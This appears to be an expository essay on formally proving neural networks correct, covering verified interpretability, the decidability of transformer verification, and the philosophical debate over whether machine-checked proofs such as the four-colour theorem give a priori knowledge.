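Addition modulo 113 is an example of a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, in which doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), reproduced the findings for 113 and extended the study to groups like this. Later researchers examined the same kind of network and proposed a different explanation.

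Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare the explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects, which gives 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. Their own explanation describes an idealised network with so much symmetry that if it gets one pair right, it gets every pair right. The proof then works as follows:

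1. A program builds the idealised network and runs it once, to find how far the score of the right answer exceeds the scores of the wrong ones.
2. For each pair, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
3. If the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right on that pair. For example, a lead of 5 survives a difference of at most 3.

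For 45 of the 100 networks, the method proved an accuracy of at least 95%, about three times as fast as running every input. For one network that Wu and colleagues use as an example, it proved 100%, so it is a theorem that this network combines any two rearrangements correctly. For about half of the networks it proved nothing, although running every input showed that they were accurate too. Many of these networks did not fit the explanation. A proof based on the rival explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for all 100 networks.

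A wrong explanation cannot lead to a false guarantee here, because the program measures the difference between the idealised and real networks instead of assuming that the explanation is right. Ordinary experiments on a network's parts are less strict. Wu and colleagues repeated experiments that earlier researchers had used to support the rival explanation, this time on a network it could not fit, and the results still seemed to support it.

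### Larger networks

People had to write each of these proof strategies by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work. A *crosscoder* is a second network, trained to describe the activity in all layers of the first using one shared list of features. A general proof strategy could then follow the features from layer to layer. Growing errors are again the difficulty. If each layer can double an error, ten layers can make it 1,024 times as large. In tests on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for some individual layers but none for the whole model.

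*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural-network verifiers to find a *circuit*, a part of a network that provably behaves like the whole network across a continuous range of inputs. This doesn't prove that the network is correct, because a circuit can also reproduce the network's mistakes.

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of much smaller networks, as a challenge. The networks perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, but ARC does not think researchers are close to understanding them fully.

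### Numbers of any length

If a network is supposed to add whole numbers of any length, running every input would never end. Mathematical induction can cover them all, provided that the network handles each step in the same way. Suppose a small network adds binary numbers one column at a time, starting from the right, and passes a carry to the next column. Let s be the sum of the two digits and the incoming carry. The outgoing carry should be 1 if s is 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The network could calculate it as

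ReLU(2s − 2.5) − ReLU(2s − 3.5),

and write down s minus twice this carry as the digit for the column.

The formula gives exactly 0 when s is at most 1.25 and 1 when s is at least 1.75. So even if the incoming carry were off by up to 0.25, the outgoing carry would be exactly right. The first carry is 0, and each correct carry leads to another, so the network is right for numbers of any length. The proof consists of this induction and a check of the eight possible combinations of two digits and a carry.

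A trained network would not have such convenient parameters, but researchers could use the bounding methods applied to aircraft networks to look for a similar guarantee, for example that an error of at most 0.25 in one carry never produces a larger error in the next. If the error could grow from column to column, the induction would fail, and a long enough sum might be wrong even if every short sum were right.

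Transformers are harder to prove things about because they have no single carry. They read the whole input at once, and each additional symbol takes attention from the others. In the networks of Gross and colleagues, the learned rule gives 11 about 53% of the weight against three 10s. In a list with ninety-nine 10s, the same rule would give 11 only about 3%, and the 10s would outweigh it, so a proof for lists of four numbers would not help with longer ones.

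### Whether a computer can decide the matter

A general verifier for transformers would have to determine whether some input, of any length, makes a given transformer produce a given output. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studied this question for *encoders*, transformers that read an input and return a single verdict.

| Arithmetic and inputs | Can one algorithm always decide? |
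|---|---|
| Exact numbers, inputs of any length | No |
| Precision that grows slowly with the length of the input | No |
| Fixed number of bits, inputs of any length | Yes, but the worst cases are extremely hard |
| Any computable encoder, with a limit on input length | Yes, but the worst cases are still hard |

The two negative results hold for a broad class of encoders common in theoretical work. In the third row, the problem is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have certificates of exponential length. In the last row, the length limit leaves finitely many inputs to try, but there may be far too many. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) shows that for certain two-layer transformers with limited input length, proving that an output never occurs is as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable.

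The proof in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* shows why exact arithmetic makes it hard to prove what a transformer does. A string of symbols can encode a multiplication. The string for 2 × 3 = 6 contains two x's, three y's and six z's, arranged in blocks with extra marker symbols so that a program can check the product by counting. A two-layer transformer can do this check. By joining such strings together, researchers can construct, for any polynomial equation, a transformer that accepts a string exactly when it encodes a solution in natural numbers. Proving that the transformer rejects every string would mean proving that the equation has no such solution, and no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether one exists.

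In that construction, the transformer rounds its numbers everywhere except in the attention step, where it must be able to count without limit. If it also rounds there, it can count only up to some maximum, and the question becomes decidable.

The same obstacle affects other designs. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* reports a 2026 result by Sälzer and colleagues that the question is undecidable for two-layer transformers with standard attention, even if the transformers ignore the order of the symbols. The one-layer case remains open. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves undecidability for state-space models, an alternative to transformers, by showing that they can simulate simple computers for which no algorithm can decide halting in general. According to *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025), a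 transformer that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can carry out any computation, so Turing's theorem applies to it directly.

None of this prevents a proof about a particular network. Real computers use a fixed number of bits, so the practical obstacle is usually time. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that verifying a simplified type of transformer can also require a very large amount of computation in the worst case, but notes that the proof needs transformers that contain enormous counters. Networks that cannot contain such counters may be much easier to verify.

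### When short tests are enough

The earlier results on length showed that if a computer can decide whether two rules are equivalent, it can also work out how long the tests need to be. The simplest case is a machine with limited memory. Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s from left to right, and its memory has two possible states. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the current symbol. Suppose also that we want to prove the network computes parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd. A correct machine can also compute parity with two states.

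If the two machines ever disagree, there is a shortest string on which they do. Together they have 2 × 2 = 4 possible combinations of states. If a combination occurred twice while they read this string, cutting out the symbols read between the two occurrences would leave a shorter string on which they still disagreed, which is impossible. All the combinations must therefore be different, so the string has at most three symbols. There are only 15 such strings, including the empty one, so a two-state network that is correct on all 15 is correct on strings of every length.

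*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) uses a related idea to explain why fixed-precision transformers also have such a length. Strings of about that length are long enough to show everything either of two transformers can do. But a memory of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so the argument about repeated combinations can't rule out a first disagreement on an astronomically long string.

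Two transformers can also agree on all short inputs and disagree on much longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* gives the example of a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that answers "yes" only to strings containing at least 2ᵖ copies of the letter a. With 32 bits, it gives the same answers as a transformer that always says "no", except on strings with more than four billion a's. No shorter test can distinguish the two, but someone who understood their parameters could do so without running any tests.

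### A correct network and a proved theorem

Wu and colleagues describe their guarantee as a proof that a mathematical object, the list of the network's parameters, has a certain property. The theorem is about the network, but the network did not supply the proof. For example, a network that adds correctly modulo 113 gives 37 for both 100 + 50 and 50 + 100. After checking all the pairs, a mathematician could conclude that the order of the two numbers never matters, whereas the network outputs only the individual sums.

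Once somebody has proved a network correct, its outputs can serve as steps in other proofs. For example, if someone proved that a network like NeuroSAT is right about every formula with up to 40 variables, that proof and a record of the network's run on such a formula could together certify that the formula is unsatisfiable.

A program can be right on every input without doing any mathematics. Suppose a program always answers "yes" when asked whether an even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never makes a mistake, but it has not proved the conjecture. Verifying that the program is always right would require proving the conjecture.

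## Whether a machine-made proof gives knowledge of a necessary truth

A proof checker can establish a theorem even if nobody has followed the proof step by step. Philosophers disagree about whether people then know the theorem in the same way as one whose proof they have read. The dispute began in the 1970s, with a proof that relied on an ordinary computer program.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries never match. It is an impossibility claim, since it means that no map needs a fifth colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. Their proof supposes that some maps do need five colours, takes one with as few countries as possible, and shows two things:

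1. The map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list.
2. It cannot contain any arrangement on the list, because four colours would then be enough for it, given that they are enough for every smaller map.

So no such map exists. The simplest arrangement of this kind is a country with three neighbours. Merging the country into one of them gives a smaller map, which needs only four colours. When the country is put back, its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for the country.

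A computer took over a month to check the 1,834 arrangements in the published list. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an estimate by one of the proof's authors that a person could check an arrangement inside a ring of 14 countries in about 3,000 hours, though less reliably. Such a ring can be coloured with four colours in 4,782,972 ways. The whole calculation is too long for one reader, but a thousand people working full time could finish it in about three years, even if every arrangement took 3,000 hours.

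Appel and Haken later wrote that their proof dismayed mathematicians who had not followed the work leading up to it, because it was so long and used computers so heavily.

### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko accepted the four-colour theorem in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), but argued that mathematicians know it only from experience. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a patient reader can work through all of it and see that the conclusion follows. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) traces the requirement that proofs be surveyable to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who linked it to being able to recognise when someone has reproduced the same proof.

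Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, identify the premise on which Tymoczko's argument depends. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has surveyed the computer's part of the proof.
2. Belief in the theorem therefore rests on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
3. People can learn this only from experience, as they do with any scientific instrument.
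4. Knowledge of the theorem is therefore empirical.

The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote Tymoczko's remark that this knowledge "must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program".

His conclusion does not make the theorem any less necessary. Someone who learns from a calculator that 17 × 23 = 391 has learned a necessary truth, even if experience is the only reason to trust the calculator.

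The second step is the most open to challenge. If running a program is an experiment, so is a long calculation on paper, since the mathematician relies on having copied and read every line correctly. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted this consequence in 1980 and concluded that mathematics had always been empirical in this sense. Secco and Pereira (2017) instead use Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments to argue that some of the alleged problems disappear. If two runs of the same calculation differ, at least one of them went wrong, whereas two measurements of a river's depth may differ because the river has changed.

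### Burge on memory and computers

The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that a computer's output can give *a priori* knowledge, meaning knowledge whose justification doesn't depend on experience. He compared the computer to memory. A mathematician writing a proof may rely on remembering that they proved a lemma that morning. The published proof cites the lemma but not the memory, and referees don't ask for evidence that the memory is reliable.

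Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* explains that Burge called a process "purely preservative" if it keeps a justification available without becoming part of it. People may rely on their memory in this way unless they have a reason to doubt it. A thermometer is different because it supplies new information about the world rather than a piece of reasoning. Burge counted Appel and Haken's computer as an aid to reasoning, like memory. If people learned that the computer had a fault, they would lose their justification for believing its output, but they did not need to prove beforehand that it had no faults.

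The comparison with memory is incomplete, because memory can only return a result that someone has already derived, and nobody had derived the computer's results before it ran. Duede and Davey, who defend Burge, address this by pointing out that the program was *mathematically transparent*. Appel and Haken understood its rules, knew what it was doing at each stage and could in principle have done the same themselves. The program had to show that the arrangements could not occur in a smallest counterexample. This is harder than checking that four colours were enough for 1,834 graphs, which is how Duede and Davey describe its task, but a person could still have followed the rules.

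Transparency matters because it lets us trust a program's method rather than only its track record. Suppose one program multiplies by the method taught in schools. If the computer carries out the instructions correctly, the answer must be right. Suppose another program is a black box that has given a million correct products. The computer may run it perfectly and still output a wrong answer. Both programs depend on working hardware, but only the second leaves us in doubt about whether its method is correct. Tymoczko's premise about reliable programs does not separate doubt about the hardware from doubt about the method.

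This leaves open whether knowledge of the theorem is strictly a priori. Tymoczko could still insist that trust in the hardware is part of the justification, while Burge held that this trust only gives people access to the justification. But a proof on paper raises the same issue, so Tymoczko's argument gives no reason to rank the computer's calculation below a long one done by hand.

### Opaque networks and transparent checkers

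Trained networks do raise the further doubt. Duede and Davey imagine one that learns to tell whether four colours are enough for a graph. It has never made a mistake, and its output for all 1,834 graphs is that four are enough. They think this would give strong inductive grounds for believing the result but no mathematical knowledge, because nobody knows what method the network is using. Burge had similarly said that an excellent record would be a reason to believe a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow, but a different kind of reason from a proof.

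If the network instead reported that four colours were not enough for one graph, a mathematician who confirmed this by hand would know it. Duede and Davey give a real example involving *cap sets*. A language model wrote programs, one of which found 512 lists of eight digits, each digit being 0, 1 or 2, such that no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The previous record was 496. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily survey this result. But any two lists determine the third that would break the rule, so a full check covers 130,816 pairs, and most people would write a short program to do it.

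Duede and Davey recommend the same approach for proofs that are too long to read. The network stores its proof in a formal language, and a transparent program checks every step. If the program finds no error, they argue, people know a priori that a correct proof exists and therefore that the theorem is true, even though the network is opaque and no human could read the proof.

The first inference relies on the checker. Anyone who believed the false Collatz disproof when Lean accepted it in July 2026 lost their justification three days later, when the kernel bug came to light. Burge's account allows for this, but it lets people trust a resource only while they have no reason to doubt it, and after that summer Lean's users had one. To remove that doubt, somebody had to find the missing check in the code and restore it. This meant reasoning about the rules the program follows, since more accepted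 proofs would not have helped.

Few mathematicians have read the kernel's code, so for most of them it is transparent only in the sense that other people understand it. They already rely on specialists in this way for theorems outside their own field.

The second inference, from a correct proof to a true theorem, assumes that the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. A proof on paper depends on the same assumptions.

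Requiring transparency may also be too strict. Researchers have proved that one small trained network correctly combines any two rearrangements of five objects. Anyone who accepts that proof need not follow each calculation, because the answer must be right if the computer runs the network correctly. Duede and Davey's rule against trusting opaque networks allows exceptions, and a network with such a proof should be one.

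### The lucky guesser

Kim and Kang consider a machine that estimates a probability, such as the chance of rain, and whose estimates eventually settle on the true value. They say the machine has learned this value only if it can also derive, from its records, axioms and definitions, that its estimates will settle there. The derivation cannot simply assume something about all the data, for example that each day's weather is independent of the last. In their view, a machine that is right without such a derivation is only a "lucky guesser".

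In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a mathematical version of the guesser, an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true (recounted in Weatherall and Wolfson 2026, *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*). The oracle would always be right, but if it gave no proofs, it would not show why.

Kim and Kang distinguish between proving that a program returned an answer and proving that the answer is true. A record of the program's run proves the former. For example, a record of NeuroSAT's run can prove that the network classified a formula as unsatisfiable, but not that the formula is unsatisfiable. An oracle lacks a proof linking its output to the truth of the statement.

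Without this link, users cannot distinguish an oracle from a machine that will eventually make a mistake. For example, a program that always answers "not positive" to Pólya's question gives the same answers as an oracle for every x from 2 to 906,150,256.

Reliabilist philosophers hold that a true belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer cannot defend it. On this view, the oracle's users might know the theorems it announces. Calling a trained network "lucky" is also harsh, because training selects parameters that give right answers on the examples. But neither point is a reason why the next answer must be right.

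### Proofs that nobody has read

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) deny that a formal check is enough. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had argued that belief in a theorem is justified only after people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. DeMillo and Lipton now apply this argument to the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. They write that an unreadable machine-made proof "fails to function as a proof at all". They argue that formal definitions may be wrong, that checking software needs to be checked, and that an unread proof has no use even if it is flawless.

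Their example of a faulty definition involves Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. By their account, mathematicians took another hundred years to work out which solids the formula covers. A formal definition can have the same kind of fault, but Lean can't check a proof until somebody has written the definition down, so critics at least have a written definition to search for faults.

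The Lean kernel checks a proof in the same way whoever wrote it, which weakens DeMillo and Lipton's argument that a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof must trust the language model's reasoning. They also cite OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts as a sign that the automated process is fragile, but none of the three had a Lean proof, so the withdrawals are better evidence for formal checking than against it. Mathematicians do still have to trust the kernel and the computer, but relying on human readers also requires trust, since they miss errors too.

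Reading and criticism are ways of finding out whether a proof is valid, but they do not make it valid. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, recall that in 2011 Edward Nelson claimed to have proved the standard axioms of arithmetic inconsistent. Most mathematicians believed otherwise, but a subtle flaw in the argument settled the matter, and Nelson withdrew the claim. People had to find the flaw, as DeMillo and Lipton would stress, but the argument would have been invalid even if everyone had believed it.

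DeMillo and Lipton's position also seems to conflict with Lipton's statement in *the four color theorem* (2009) that Appel and Haken had turned the conjecture into a theorem, even though no human could check their proof. The two views are compatible if people need to understand only the overall argument. Lipton remembers Haken explaining the proof to a full room at Yale. In 2026 Lipton and DeMillo still accept machine-assisted case analysis, and they challenge AI companies to send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to present one result and answer questions. That is a reasonable condition for asking mathematicians to spend time on a result, but it is too strict a condition for establishing that the result is true.

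Pantsar (2024), in *Theorem proving in artificial neural networks*, also leaves the final judgement to the mathematical community, but expects it to assess machine-made proofs much as it assesses human ones.

### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians share DeMillo and Lipton's concern for understanding but do not doubt machine-made proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson quote William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand it, and had little to do with whether it was true. He compared them to beginners who print the first 10,000 primes and then realise that a list of answers was not what they wanted.

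OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof caused a similar reaction, which shows that a proof can make mathematicians certain of a result without helping them understand it. Few doubted the result once Lean had checked it, but Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the paper would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. James Maynard of Oxford said the aim had been human understanding as well as an answer.

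DeMillo and Lipton report that Terence Tao responded to the October manuscripts by saying that mathematics had put too much emphasis on solving problems and too little on explaining and absorbing the solutions. He also warned that undigested machine solutions can "contaminate" a problem by discouraging people from looking for a more illuminating approach, so even a valid proof could do harm.

When a proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, understanding it also provides some evidence that it is correct. Klowden and Tao describe a "smell test", in which experienced mathematicians form an impression of an argument before checking its steps. A clear strategy counts in the argument's favour, because a sign error in such a proof is more likely to be repairable. Language models learn to write text that resembles good proofs, which makes this test less reliable. A formal check does not depend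 on how convincing a proof looks.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have "epistemic value", by which they mean serving mathematicians' purposes. A correct proof may concern something nobody cares about or teach its readers nothing, while a flawed one may introduce a fruitful method. They contrast their view with Jeremy Avigad's, that an informal statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal proof. Both views can be right about a machine-checked proof. Weatherall and Wolfson say that justification is not their main concern, and they accept that mathematicians' correct proofs can generally be formalised. They object to treating formal correctness as the source of a proof's value.

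A long calculation can be just as certain as a general proof but explain much less. Adding up the first hundred odd numbers establishes that the total is 10,000. The proof by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n² establishes the same total, shows why it holds, and gives the total for the first 101 without more addition.

### The objection from human learning

People also learn mathematics from a limited number of examples and explanations. If learning this way prevented a system from establishing necessary truths, people could not establish any either. Leibniz would reply that some of the ideas involved are innate. But if evolution produced those ideas, they also came from a finite history, and being born with a belief does not make it true.

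The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* supports the comparison with evidence that people find formal reasoning hard. In one study by its author, participants worked through examples of groups similar to clock arithmetic, then scored close to chance on questions about the general rules. Even adults may follow a newly taught systematic pattern only 70% to 90% of the time. The author argues that people are mainly good at recognising patterns and make up for their weakness at logic by writing symbols down.

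Long multiplication shows how this helps. To work out 347 × 28, most people recall a few memorised products, such as 8 × 7 = 56, and do the rest on paper. They multiply 347 by 8 to get 2,776 and by 20 to get 6,940, then add the two to get 9,716. Each step is simple enough for even an error-prone person to do, and another person can check it.

The objection refutes the claim that a learned system can never establish a necessary truth, but it does not show that any particular network has done so. Establishing such a truth requires a procedure that covers every case and that somebody can check. A mathematician's strong feeling that Goldbach's conjecture is true does not meet this requirement, and neither does a network's output of 0.999.

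### Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply

The best reply draws on *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's criticism of *connectionism*, the use of neural networks as models of the mind. They argued that human thought is *systematic*. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". They explained this by saying that thoughts are built from parts and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. A network could learn one ability in such a pair without the other, so its design does not explain why people have both.

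If they are right, human learning is a poor guide to what networks can do. People may learn mathematics from examples, but their minds already apply rules to the form of a statement, and such rules work for every P and Q. A network trained only on examples may have learned something slightly different, like the one that confuses "strictly greater" with "greater than or equal".

Connectionists reply that people are much less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, and point to error rates like those above. Such error rates do not settle the matter, because a system can follow a rule and still make mistakes. A calculator with a failing battery may give wrong answers even though its circuits implement the rules of arithmetic.

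Stronger evidence comes from networks that have learned an exact rule, such as the one proved to combine rearrangements correctly. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for such networks but said they would merely be implementing a symbol system. That may matter for a theory of the mind, but someone who wants correct answers needs only that training produced the rule and that somebody proved it correct.

A proof checker also applies its rules by form alone, so a network combined with a checker can rely on the checker for the systematic part. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* describes such checkers as tools that an intelligent system uses, not as the source of its intelligence. It notes that Google DeepMind's Olympiad system did better in 2025 working in ordinary language than its predecessor had with Lean. That is evidence about how systems find proofs, but people still had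 to mark the 2025 proofs to establish that they were valid.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's supporters could still ask who judges whether the rules are valid. A checker can confirm that a step follows the rule "from P and Q, infer P", but this does not show that the rule is valid. A truth table shows that the rule never leads from truth to falsehood, but inferring this from the table already relies on rules. At some point a reasoner has to see that a step is valid without appealing to another rule. It is disputed whether a trained network can do this or only produce the right words. Teachers cannot observe this ability directly in their pupils either, so they ask for written reasoning and check the steps.
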